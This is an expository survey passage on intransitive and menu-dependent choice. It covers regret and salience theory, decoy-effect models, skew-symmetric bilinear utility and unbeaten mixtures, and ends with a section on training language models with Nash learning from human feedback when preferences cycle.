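People reverse their preferences, and some probably have preferences that cycle. The evidence is much weaker for the mechanism that regret theory and salience theory share, in which the largest difference between outcomes in the same state has a disproportionate influence on choice. Most of the direct support for this mechanism came from experiments that also changed how the options were laid out. When Loewenfeld and Zheng removed other reasons to prefer one option, so that even a slight sensitivity to correlation should have shown up, almost nobody behaved as the theories predict.

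The minority who prefer Y to X also cannot account for the usual preference reversals, at least if they choose whichever option pays more in most states. Such a person would take any certain sum over the long shot, because the long shot pays nothing on 70 of the 100 tickets. She would take the likely bet over any certain sum below £8, because the bet pays £8 on 60 tickets. She would therefore price the likely bet higher, whereas most people who reverse their preferences price the long shot higher.

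## Models in which the menu sets the weights

Adding a third option can reverse people's ranking of the first two, even when no risk is involved. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) describes a choice between two toasters, one priced at $20 and a better one at $30. Most people in experiments take the $20 toaster. If the menu also includes a third toaster, barely better than the second but priced at $50, they switch to the $30 one. This violates menu independence, because the $50 toaster, which researchers call a decoy, changes the ranking of the other two.

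Three models explain decoys by letting the menu determine how much each attribute of an option counts, such as its price or quality. Write uₖ(xₖ) for the utility a person gets from option x's level of attribute k. If she weighed every attribute correctly, she would add up these utilities and choose the option with the highest total. In the models, she instead maximizes

w₁u₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ),

where the weights w depend on the menu. The weights affect what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it afterwards, so a decoy can lead her into a mistake.

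### How the models set the weights

Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013), in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that people focus on the attributes in which their options differ most. The range of an attribute, Δₖ, is the gap between the highest and lowest utility that it provides on the menu. The attribute's weight is g(Δₖ), where g is an increasing function. Someone comparing life in California with life in the Midwest may therefore think too much about the climate and too little about the many things that are similar in both places.

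Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use the same range but assume that a wider range lowers the weight. A $5,000 difference in salary looks large if the available jobs pay between $108,000 and $113,000, and small if they pay between $68,000 and $153,000. One of their formulas for the weight is

w(Δ) = 1 − ρ + ρ/(Δ + ξ),

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1, and ξ is positive. At ρ = 0, the range has no effect. They also require w(Δ) × Δ to increase with Δ. Otherwise, someone who likes apples more than oranges might choose an orange over an apple, because the wider range of the apple attribute would lower its weight too much.

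If each of two options has a single advantage, both models predict that people choose the one with the larger advantage, as they would with equal weights. Their predictions differ when one option's advantages are spread over more attributes. Suppose one option gives utilities of 2, 3 and 0 on three attributes and another gives 0, 0 and 5. The totals are equal, but people choose the first option under relative thinking, because its two smaller advantages get higher weights, and the second under focusing, because its large advantage attracts the most attention.

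Relative thinking can therefore produce a preference reversal even when no option is risky. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, and one option gives utilities of 4.1 and 0 while another gives 2 and 2. The person chooses the first, because its advantage of 2.1 on one attribute outweighs the second's advantage of 2 on the other. She prices each option by comparing it with money, which is a third attribute. She prices the first at 4.10 but the option she rejected at 4.52, because it has two separate advantages over the money. Bushong and colleagues describe a similar case that starts from a tie. Focusing has the opposite effect on prices, making people undervalue options whose advantages are spread out.

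Bordalo and colleagues extend salience theory to consumer goods by comparing each attribute of a good with that attribute's average on the menu. They measure the contrast with the same kind of salience function σ as for gambles. For each good, the more salient attribute gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ), where a δ below 1 means attention is uneven. Different attributes can be salient for different goods, so two goods on the same menu can have different weights. The other two models give every option on the menu the same weights.

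Their main example is a shop that sells one wine for $10 and a better one for $20. The customer values the wines at $20 and $30, so either would leave her $10 better off. The average price is $15 and the average quality is $25, which makes price salient for both. With δ = 0.7, she values the cheap wine at 4.7 and the better one at 1.2, net of price, and buys the cheap one. The shop then adds a third wine, which she also values at $30 but which costs $30. The average price rises to $20, so the better wine's price no longer stands out and its quality does. She now values the better wine at 18.8, net of price, and buys it.

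Relative thinking predicts the same switch, because the new wine doubles the range of prices and leaves the range of quality unchanged. The two models make different predictions about decoys meant to help the cheap wine. In the salience model, a decoy that is a bad deal makes the better wine's quality stand out even more, so it cannot move a customer from the better wine to the cheap one. In the relative-thinking model, a decoy of very low quality widens the range of quality, which lowers the weight on quality and helps the cheap wine. A 1995 survey by Heath and Chatterjee, cited by Bordalo and colleagues, favours the salience model, because it found that decoys usually increase demand for high-quality goods but not for low-quality ones.

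### One decoy, three predictions

Suppose option A gives utilities of 6 and 3 on two attributes, and option B gives 3 and 6. In all three models, a person choosing between just these two is indifferent. Now suppose there is also an option D, which gives 5 and 0. It is worse than A on both attributes, but better than B on the first. Adding D leaves the range of the first attribute at 3 but increases the range of the second from 3 to 6. The table shows the resulting weights and values for simple versions of the models.

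| Model | Weights for A | Weights for B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing, g(Δ) = Δ | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 36 | 45 |
| Relative thinking, ρ = 0.5, ξ = 1 | 0.63 and 0.57 | 0.63 and 0.57 | 5.46 | 5.30 |
| Salience, δ = 0.7 | 1.18 and 0.82 | 0.82 and 1.18 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

Focusing makes B more attractive, because the second attribute now gets more attention and B is better on it. Relative thinking makes A more attractive, because A's disadvantage of 3 on the second attribute looks smaller against a range of 6.

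Under the salience model, A and B remain tied. Before D was added, each option's weaker attribute stood out. D lowers the average of the second attribute to 3, so each option's stronger attribute now stands out. No decoy that is worse than A on both attributes can break this tie, because such a decoy shifts attention to both options' strengths or to neither. The salience model therefore explains decoys that work through price and quality better than it explains this symmetrical case.

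### Experiments on decoys and ranges

In experiments, adding an option like D usually makes people more likely to choose A. Huber, Payne and Puto first showed this in 1982, and Bushong and colleagues list several later studies that found the same effect with real stakes. Relative thinking predicts this result, and focusing predicts the opposite. Kőszegi and Szeidl suggest that people may dismiss extremely bad options before these can affect their focus. But people who dismissed D would still be indifferent between A and B, so this does not explain the preference for A.

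The range may not be the whole explanation either. *The Attraction Effect and Its Explanations* (Castillo, 2020) reproduced the decoy effect in risky choices with real incentives, but the effect was smaller than earlier studies had reported, and no existing explanation fully accounted for it. *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* (Daviet and Webb, 2019) added a second decoy within the existing ranges. If only ranges matter, this should not change the relative popularity of the other options, but people became less likely, on average, to choose the option the decoys were meant to help.

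Decoys may also matter less when people name prices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that asking people for a price makes them think of standards outside the menu, such as what similar goods cost.

Other experiments varied the ranges directly. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) changed the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products. Participants could buy either version or neither, and Somerville shows in a supplement that, at some prices, the theory implies that one of these three options serves only as a decoy. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17%.

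Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine they were about to buy a phone for $500 and could save $5 by filling in a 15-minute survey. One group had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a shopping trip of 5 to 55 minutes. The other had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a trip of 15 to 45 minutes. The first group was more willing to do the survey, which again fits relative thinking, because $5 is a larger part of a narrow price range.

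Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström, in *Differences Attract*, found the opposite effect. When they added options that widened the range of an option's strongest attribute, people chose that option more often, as focusing predicts. In their experiments the options were series of payments, and each payment date counted as an attribute. The effect was weaker when the payments appeared as numbers instead of graphs, or when participants had to wait before answering.

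In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of attributes explains these conflicting results. About 400 people in each condition ranked four work contracts. One always paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and another always paid £2.70 for 12 images. The other two, one obviously the best and one obviously the worst, widened either the range of pay or the range of work. In the more complex version, every contract also included two other tasks, translating numbers into letters and waiting at the screen.

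The table shows how many people ranked the contract with less counting above the better-paid one. A wider range of work should make the contract with less counting more popular if wide ranges attract attention, and less popular if they make differences look smaller.

| Condition | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
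| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Two attributes, under time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

The focusing effect was clear with four attributes and almost absent with two. Focusing also appeared with two attributes when participants were offered a bonus for answering within 30 seconds, although the evidence that time pressure caused the change is weaker (p = 0.08). Average pay and workload were the same for both ranges, so the 2013 salience model predicts no difference in any condition.

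The two-attribute result also conflicts with an earlier experiment by Bushong and colleagues, who used nearly the same design and found a relative-thinking effect of 10.8 points. Their participants came from a different online platform and answered faster, taking a median of 19 seconds instead of 35. But haste is unlikely to explain the difference, because Bondi and colleagues found that time pressure pushed people towards focusing. The contracts in the earlier experiment also involved more work and a wider range of it, which may have made relative thinking more likely.

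Both effects could operate in the same choice. People might first select the attributes with the widest ranges and then judge differences within each attribute relative to its range. Bondi and colleagues represent this by multiplying a focusing weight by a relative-thinking weight. With only two attributes there is little to select from, so relative thinking can dominate, while a longer list gives focusing more influence. This would reconcile most of the decoy experiments with Bondi and colleagues' result for four attributes. However, the focusing weight rises with an attribute's range and the relative-thinking weight falls, so their product can rise or fall. The combined model therefore makes predictions only if it specifies in advance when each part dominates.

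### What the models rule out

If utility can depend on the menu in any way at all, no set of choices can refute the theory. For every menu, one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else. The person then maximizes this utility on every menu, even if she chose by rolling dice. A menu-dependent model therefore makes testable predictions only if it limits how utility can change from one menu to another.

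Focusing and relative thinking limit this by making the weights depend only on ranges, and each specifies whether a wider range raises or lowers the weight. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as an attribute. Kőszegi and Szeidl warn that one could choose the attributes to get a desired result, and suggest fixed conventions, such as treating quality and price as separate attributes. In some cases, a person's choices can show what she treats as an attribute. Bushong and colleagues adapt a test from Kőszegi and Szeidl that uses a car and a radio. The researcher finds the highest price someone would pay for the car, then the most she would add to get the radio, and offers her both for the sum. If she treats the radio as part of the car, she is indifferent. If she treats it as a separate attribute, relative thinking predicts that she will buy and focusing predicts that she will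 not.

In *A Behavioral Foundation for Endogenous Salience*, Ellis and Masatlioglu (2019) work out exactly which choices the salience model allows when options have two desirable attributes. They prove that every salience function satisfying the model's assumptions identifies the same attribute as salient, so one doesn't need to know a person's own function, which nobody can observe. For each attribute, one divides the larger of the option's level and the menu average by the smaller, and the attribute with the higher ratio is salient. When only A and B are available, both averages are 4.5. A's ratios are 6/4.5 = 1.33 and 4.5/3 = 1.5, so its second attribute is salient.

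Since the menu reveals which attribute is salient for each option, one can check the following six conditions against a person's choices:

1. Salience-SARP: choices from different menus never form a cycle unless the salient attribute of one of the options changes between menus.
2. Regional linearity: if every option has the same salient attribute, mixing them all with a fixed option in the same proportion does not change the choice, provided that this attribute stays salient.
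3. Regional monotonicity: between two options with the same salient attribute, the person never chooses one that is worse on one attribute and no better on the other.
4. Salient dimension overvalued: if an option fails to beat another when its stronger attribute is salient for both, she will not choose it over the other when its weaker attribute is salient for both.
5. Reflection: if the two attributes trade places in every option, they also trade places in the chosen one.
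6. Regional continuity: small changes to the options do not cause sudden changes in choice while the salient attributes stay the same.

The salience model, with a single number for the extra weight on the salient attribute, describes a person's choices if and only if they satisfy all six conditions. The first condition is a weaker form of menu independence. If someone picks x when y is available, she may pick y over x from another menu only if the salient attribute of x or y has changed. Reflection is also demanding, because it requires her to be indifferent between (6, 3) and (3, 6) when nothing else is available. Ellis and Masatlioglu note that it can be relaxed.

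Regional monotonicity applies only to options with the same salient attribute, so a person can choose an option that is worse on both attributes. Suppose a menu contains (110, 15), (100, 12) and (30, 3), so that the averages are 80 and 10. The second attribute is salient for the first option, because 15/10 is greater than 110/80. The first attribute is salient for the second option. If the salient attribute gets a weight of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4, the first option is worth 53.0 and the second 64.8. The person therefore chooses (100, 12) over (110, 15). The focusing and relative thinking models never allow this, because they apply the same positive weights to every option on the menu. Bordalo and colleagues offer a smoother version of their model that avoids the problem under general conditions.

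*Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) limits the effect of the menu without using attributes. Each menu's reference point is the available option that ranks highest in a fixed ranking of all options, called the reference order. The reference point determines the utility function that the person applies to the whole menu. She uses the same utility function for all menus with the same reference point, so her choices from those menus satisfy menu independence. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus containing at least two of them, but at most ten utility functions.

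The corresponding axiom, which makes no reference to reference points, requires every menu to contain some option such that menu independence holds among all the smaller menus that still include it. Lim proves that for a finite set of options, choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some reference order and set of utility functions describe them.

The axiom allows the usual decoy effect. Suppose someone picks B from A and B, picks A when D is added, and never picks D. Her choices are consistent on every menu that includes D, so D can be the reference point. But no reference order fits someone who picks D from all three even though she would choose either A or B over D in a pair. If A or D is the reference point, removing B should not change her choice from D to A. If B is the reference point, removing A should not change her choice from D to B.

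Lim also applies the idea to gambles, with the safest option on the menu as the reference point. A safer reference point makes the utility function more concave, so the person is more cautious. This explains the Allais paradox, because the first choice includes a certain million, which makes people cautious, and the second doesn't. In the model, a person violates the independence axiom only if she also violates menu independence.

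This version cannot produce the cycle that matches the common preference reversal. In that cycle, she prefers the long shot to the sure sum and the sure sum to the likely bet. The sure sum is the reference point in both choices, so the same utility function applies to both. With u(£0) = 0, the two choices imply that 0.3u(£18) > 0.6u(£8), or u(£18) > 2u(£8). But when the sure sum is absent, she chooses the likely bet over the long shot, which requires u(£18) < 2u(£8). She would have to become more cautious when the safest option disappears, but Lim's model requires the reverse. The model allows the opposite cycle, which far fewer subjects made in the 1991 experiment.

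## Choosing from three or more options when preferences cycle

The regret margins determine which option the regret-averse chooser picks from any two of the three, but not which she picks when all three are available. The usual rule is to take an option that no other option beats. Every option here loses to another: the likely bet to the sure sum, the sure sum to the long shot, and the long shot to the likely bet. Loomes and Sugden took up this problem in their 1987 paper, and Bleichrodt and Wakker called it a limitation of every intransitive theory of pairwise choice. Shops, insurers and employers seldom offer exactly two options, so such a theory has few uses outside the laboratory without a further rule.

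When a person's pairwise preferences among three options form a cycle, any rule that picks one of the three with certainty must violate menu independence, because she would choose one of the other options over it if only those two were available. Some theorists accept this violation and let regret depend on the whole menu. Others let her randomize.

### Regret over a whole menu

Herweg and Müller compare the main extensions of regret theory. Loomes and Sugden's original proposal gives each option an action weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. Let V(A, B) be the probability-weighted sum of M(a, b), the utility of getting a and missing b. The value of A on a larger menu is then the sum, over every other option B, of

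[w_B / (1 − w_A)] × V(A, B).

This is a weighted average of how A would feel against each alternative.

The pairwise margins determine Q but not M, so evaluating the three options with the formula requires one more assumption. The simplest is that she feels regret but no rejoicing. With C(x) = x^0.8, Q(d) = d^1.5 and equal action weights, the likely bet is worth 1.79, the sure sum 1.26 and the long shot 1.11, so she picks the likely bet. But if the long shot's weight is below about 0.14 and the other two options split the rest equally, she picks the sure sum. Loomes and Sugden hoped to develop a theory of these weights, but Herweg and Müller know of none.

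Applied work mostly follows John Quiggin, who proposed in 1994 that people compare each payoff only with the best one available in the same state. Writing m for that best payoff, A is at least as good as B exactly when

p₁[M(a₁, m₁) − M(b₁, m₁)] + … + pₙ[M(aₙ, mₙ) − M(bₙ, mₙ)] ≥ 0.

Quiggin argued for this form on the grounds that an option should not affect the choice if another option on the menu pays at least as much in every state. Otherwise, a seller could steer customers by adding options nobody would want.

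With the same functions, she picks the option with the smallest total of Q(C(m) − C(x)), weighted by probability. The table shows these shortfalls.

| Option | Tickets 1–30 (best: £18) | Tickets 31–60 (best: £8) | Tickets 61–100 (best: £4.30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 3.17 | 0 | 2.30 | 5.48 |
| Long shot | 0 | 3.64 | 2.30 | 5.94 |
| Sure sum | 5.42 | 0.89 | 0 | 6.31 |

She picks the likely bet. If the long shot is withdrawn, the best payoff on tickets 1–30 drops to £8. The totals become 2.30 for the likely bet and 1.78 for the sure sum, so she switches to the sure sum. The long shot had added 3.17 to the likely bet's total but 4.53 to the sure sum's, because the sure sum already fell short on those tickets and a convex Q makes any further shortfall count for more.

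People's choices do not always meet Quiggin's requirement, though it may be sensible. Herweg and Müller cite an experiment by Bordalo in which adding a third gamble, which paid less than one of the original two in every state, shifted demand between those two.

The choices of another kind of regret minimizer, who does not know the odds, also depend on the menu. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti 2023), a player thinks the chance that her opponent plays right is between 25% and 100%. Her action u yields 5 if he plays left and 0 if he plays right, m yields 3 or 0, c yields 1 or 3, and d yields 1 or 2. She wants to minimize her highest expected regret across these odds. This figure is 3 for u, m and c, so she is indifferent among them. Without u, it is still 3 for m but only 1.5 for c, and she strictly prefers c.

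Salience theory also needs an extension, and Bordalo and colleagues compare an option's payoff in each state with the average payoff of the other options in that state. The local thinker with δ = 0.6 then values the long shot at £4.52, the sure sum at £4.30 and the likely bet at £4.22, so she picks the long shot, although she would take the likely bet over it in a pair. On tickets 1–30 the likely bet's £8 is close to the others' average of £11.15, so those winnings attract little attention. Two people whose pairwise choices form the same cycle can therefore make different choices when offered all three options. Herweg and Müller find little evidence on how well any of these extensions predicts real choices, because experimenters have mostly tested pairs.

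### A utility for pairs of gambles

Peter Fishburn's version of the theory, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of gambles instead of a utility to each gamble. The person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. The number comes from comparisons between outcomes:

φ(p, q) = the sum of p(a) × q(b) × φ(a, b) over all outcomes a and b.

Like Ψ in generalized regret theory, φ is skew-symmetric, so φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). Bilinearity means that when two gambles are mixed, the mixture's φ against any gamble is the average of the two gambles' φs against it, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

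Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that some φ describes a person's preferences if and only if they satisfy three axioms:

1. Continuity: a strict preference survives small enough changes in the probabilities.
2. Convexity: if two gambles are both better than r, so is any mixture of them. The same holds for gambles that are worse than r, at least as good as r, or no better than r.
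3. Symmetry: if q ~ ½p + ½r and λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

Fishburn explained symmetry as the idea that p is preferable to q to the same degree that q is inferior to p, and was unsure whether to call it a testable hypothesis or a convention. The axioms do not include transitivity, and adding both it and independence turns φ(p, q) into u(p) − u(q), which is expected utility.

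When two gambles depend on separate draws, p(a) × q(b) is the probability of getting a when the other gamble would have paid b. If φ(a, b) is the function Ψ(a, b) of generalized regret theory, the two theories then coincide. But with separate draws, the regret-averse chooser prefers the long shot to the likely bet by 0.66, and her cycle disappears. It arises only when the options share the same tickets. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) covers that case by applying φ within each state and weighting the results by the states' probabilities.

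Besides regret aversion, φ can describe a preference for whichever gamble is more likely to give the better outcome, as Blavatskyy (2006) shows in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*. The minority who chose Y over X may have had this preference.

### A mixture that no option beats

Suppose the regret-averse chooser can let a spinner decide, giving the likely bet probability x, the long shot y and the sure sum z. By bilinearity, the margin of this mixture over any option is the average of the margins of its parts. She needs a mixture that no option beats, and since the three options form a cycle, it must tie with each of them:

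- against the likely bet: −0.46y + 0.52z = 0
- against the long shot: 0.46x − 1.39z = 0
- against the sure sum: −0.52x + 1.39y = 0

The solution is x : y : z = 1.39 : 0.52 : 0.46, so each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Dividing the unrounded margins by their total gives 58.6% for the likely bet, 21.9% for the long shot and 19.5% for the sure sum.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that every finite menu has such a mixture. Suppose one player picks a mixture p, another picks q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). By the theorem, the most the first player can guarantee herself equals the least to which the second can hold her. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the players are in mirror-image positions, so this amount equals its own negative and must be zero. The first player therefore has a mixture that guarantees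 her at least zero, which means that nothing on the menu beats it. For longer menus, *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows that linear programming can find the best choice.

Randomizing also restores a form of menu independence. Brandl and Brandt consider menus that include every mixture of their options. They prove that a person's choices maximize some continuous and convex preference, transitive or not, if and only if those choices satisfy two conditions, contraction and expansion. Contraction means that if she chooses something from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Expansion means that if she chooses something from each of two menus, she also chooses it when the menus are combined. The cycle is compatible with these conditions because removing any of the three options also removes the 59–22–20 mixture.

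A mixture can be a division of resources instead of a lottery. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates vote on how to divide a budget. Every delegate has a transitive ranking, but majorities prefer proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The unbeaten mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, with no weight on a fourth proposal, D. The delegates can split the budget in those proportions.

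The solution gives odd results when one person is choosing among gambles. If the likely bet's prize rises from £8 to £8.20, its probability in the unbeaten mixture falls from 58.6% to 56.8%, while the sure sum's rises from 19.5% to 27.6%. This happens because the better prize widens the likely bet's margin over the long shot, which determines the sure sum's probability.

The spinner also has to select one option, and if it selects the likely bet, she would rather have the sure sum. *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986) treats mixing as a way to resolve the dilemma of cyclic preferences, but mixing resolves it only if she sticks with the result.

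LaValle and Fishburn's (1988) *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* examines two-stage choices, in which a person first picks a smaller menu and then picks from it. Suppose she must first either take the sure sum or keep the other two options open. If she looks ahead, she knows that she would later choose the likely bet over the long shot, and she prefers the sure sum to the likely bet, so she takes the sure sum now. The same reasoning leads her to the long shot or the likely bet when that is the option offered alone, so whoever groups the options determines which one she ends up with.

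LaValle and Fishburn found that one-stage and two-stage procedures always agree when preferences are transitive but can differ radically when they are not. They accept that this counts in favour of transitivity, but they think intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in so many situations that a theory of rational choice should not exclude them.

### Cyclic preferences or a taste for randomizing

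If people randomize, an observer sees only how often they choose each option. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that such frequencies cannot separate a large class of nontransitive preferences from transitive preferences combined with a taste for randomizing. Each option a has a value vₐ of its own, such as what someone would pay for it with nothing else in view. Her strength of preference for it, Tₐ(v), may depend on the values of everything on the menu. The result needs three assumptions:

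1. Continuity: Tₐ(v) changes continuously with the values.
2. Proportionality: she chooses a with probability pₐ(v), which is Tₐ(v) divided by the total of T over the menu.
3. Cyclic monotonicity: for any list of value assignments v¹, …, vⁿ, with vⁿ⁺¹ = v¹, the sum of pₐ(vⁱ)(vₐⁱ − vₐⁱ⁺¹) over all options and all steps is at least zero.

In the simplest case, cyclic monotonicity means that raising an option's value never makes a person less likely to choose it. Without this condition, the model would fit any data.

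Given continuity and proportionality, cyclic monotonicity holds if and only if there is a convex function K for which her choice probabilities are the unique maximum of

v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ − K(p).

Here the values no longer interact, and K(p) is the penalty for choosing with probabilities p. The proof uses a theorem of convex analysis, by which a cyclically monotone rule gives the slopes of some convex function f. A standard transformation of f then yields K. If K is the sum of pₐ ln pₐ, for example, she chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to its value, which is the logit rule common in economics.

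The equivalence applies to only one menu at a time. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, the long shot over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the likely bet, each 80% of the time. Each pair is a separate menu and can have its own K, so the theorem fits all three frequencies without implying that a single ranking produces them. The equivalence also excludes anyone who always picks the unbeaten mixture, since a better prize can make her less likely to choose the likely bet. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude that researchers who want to identify nontransitive preferences need other evidence as well, such as the response times that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used.

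### Training language models on cyclic preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on comparisons between responses. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns a score r for each response. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets the probability that people prefer y to y′ at 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))), so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Pooled comparisons can cycle, as the delegates' votes did, even when each person's ranking is transitive. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgments and the verdicts of language-model judges as routinely intransitive.

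In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the scores with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Subtracting ½ from P gives a skew-symmetric φ. A policy assigns a probability to each response to each prompt, and they look for one whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. This is Fishburn's unbeaten mixture, and the minimax theorem again guarantees that it exists.

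One example from Munos and colleagues has three responses and three types of people, who make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. People prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability 0.65, y₁ to y₃ with probability 0.675, and y₃ to y₂ with probability 0.675. A reward model scores y₁ slightly higher than the others, so a model trained to maximize reward always answers y₁, even though people usually prefer y₂. The unbeaten policy gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30%. Its probabilities change gradually with the mix of people, whereas the reward-maximizing answer can jump from y₁ to y₂ after a tiny change in that mix. Munos and colleagues consider the unbeaten policy better aligned with a diverse population.

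In practice, developers also penalize a policy for moving away from the model they started with. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, and that their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it when a table can list the probability of every response. For real language models, they use an approximation, which they tested on summarizing text. No policy beats the equilibrium policy when the penalties are counted, but people may still prefer another policy's responses to its responses more than half the time.

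Even the exact solution does not make a model's preferences consistent. The guarantee covers only how often people prefer its responses, averaged over prompts, and the preference model still contains the cycle. In the example, the trained model gives three different responses to the same prompt, and people prefer some other response to each of them. If one response beats all the others, the unpenalized solution always gives it. But the theory does not imply that the model will choose transitively when asked to compare gambles, or even its own answers.

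*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the same game to generative diffusion models. Other research has the two players move in turn. In a method by Pásztor and colleagues, described in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, one policy gives an answer and a second learns to produce one people would prefer to that answer. When preferences cycle, the second policy always has a better reply available.

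Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly updates a model towards responses that beat its own current ones. In theory, the average of the successive policies converges to the unbeaten one. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Over three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o also supplied the training ratings, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge, and the result comes from a single run.

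Tsai and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version. It uses limited samples, keeps only pairs whose ratings differ widely, and ends with one selected model instead of the average. Its training data may also contain none of the cycles that motivated the method. The annotator rates each response on a numerical scale, and in these experiments each prompt got new responses in only one round, so the ratings put the responses to any given prompt in a transitive order before training begins.

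## Counting the forgone option as part of the outcome

A defender of transitivity can deny that the regret-averse chooser's preferences form a cycle. Suppose she takes the long shot, draws ticket 45 and wins nothing. If she turned down the likely bet, she knows she could have had £8, and if she turned down the sure sum, she knows she could have had £4.30. If these are different outcomes, her three pairwise choices involve six options rather than three. This reply is a form of redescription, which counts features of the choice, such as what the chooser gave up, as part of the outcome.

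In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell suggested that expected utility theory may only appear to fail, because money alone does not fully describe an outcome. He added regret to the description of each outcome and kept expected utility as the rule for choosing. He thought this could make the theory more convincing as advice and better at prediction.

Loomes and Sugden's general formula can be read the same way. Their M(x, y), the utility of getting x and missing out on y, can serve as an ordinary utility function for outcomes with two parts.

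### The cycle with finer outcomes

The pair (x, y) means getting x after passing up y. If she takes the likely bet over the long shot, she gets (£8, £18) on tickets 1–30, (£8, £0) on tickets 31–60 and (£0, £0) on the rest. If she takes it over the sure sum, she gets (£8, £4.30) on tickets 1–60 and (£0, £4.30) on the rest. The two versions of the likely bet have no outcome in common.

The table gives the expected utility of all six options, with C(x) = x^0.8 and Q(d) = d^1.5 as before. Her pairwise choices do not reveal how much of Q comes from regret and how much from rejoicing, so the table shows two possibilities.

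| She takes | She passes up | Regret only | Regret and equal rejoicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | Long shot | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Long shot | Likely bet | 0.97 | 2.87 |
| Long shot | Sure sum | 1.25 | 3.82 |
| Sure sum | Long shot | −0.14 | 2.43 |
| Sure sum | Likely bet | 2.67 | 3.45 |
| Likely bet | Sure sum | 2.15 | 2.93 |

Rows one and two describe her first choice, rows three and four her second, and rows five and six her third. She takes the option with the higher utility each time. Either column alone accounts for all three choices with a single utility function.

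She preferred the likely bet to the long shot and the long shot to the sure sum, so transitivity required her to prefer the likely bet to the sure sum, which she did not. This contradiction disappears once the forgone option counts as part of the outcome. The long shot she rejects in the first choice then includes passing up the likely bet, while the one she accepts in the second includes passing up the sure sum, so they are different options. Transitivity connects two preferences only if they share an option, and no two of her preferences do.

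### Comparisons that no menu can offer

The axioms now apply to all six options, so she must also rank the likely bet after passing up the sure sum against the likely bet after passing up the long shot. She can never face that choice, because when she chooses between two options, the one she passes up is always the other one on the menu. Each of the six can therefore be offered only against the one that swaps what she gets and what she passes up.

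So her choices between the gambles leave most of the ranking undetermined. Taking the long shot after passing up the sure sum ranks fourth in the first column of utilities and first in the second, yet she makes the same three choices under both.

Completeness also requires her to make even stranger comparisons, such as ranking £8 after passing up £18 against £5 she was given without having a choice to make. Savage's theory further assumes that for every outcome, some option yields it in every state, whatever else is available, so she would have to evaluate "nothing, after passing up £8" even when there was no £8 to pass up.

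Impossible options arise even without regret. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that standard theories allow any outcome to be paired with any state. For example, a gamble might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss cannot determine the weather. To rank this gamble, a person has to imagine being offered it.

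The theory that Broome introduces as an alternative, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, avoids such gambles. Its options are propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends", and people evaluate them using their actual beliefs about causes. If A can come true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, then

U(A) = P(A₁ | A)U(A₁) + P(A₂ | A)U(A₂),

where P(A₁ | A) is the probability of A₁ given A. The regret-averse chooser would still have to rank the two versions of the likely bet, but she could do so as she would rank two pieces of news. Broome thinks the theory may be open to serious objections as an account of decisions, but that these do not affect it as an account of how people value things.

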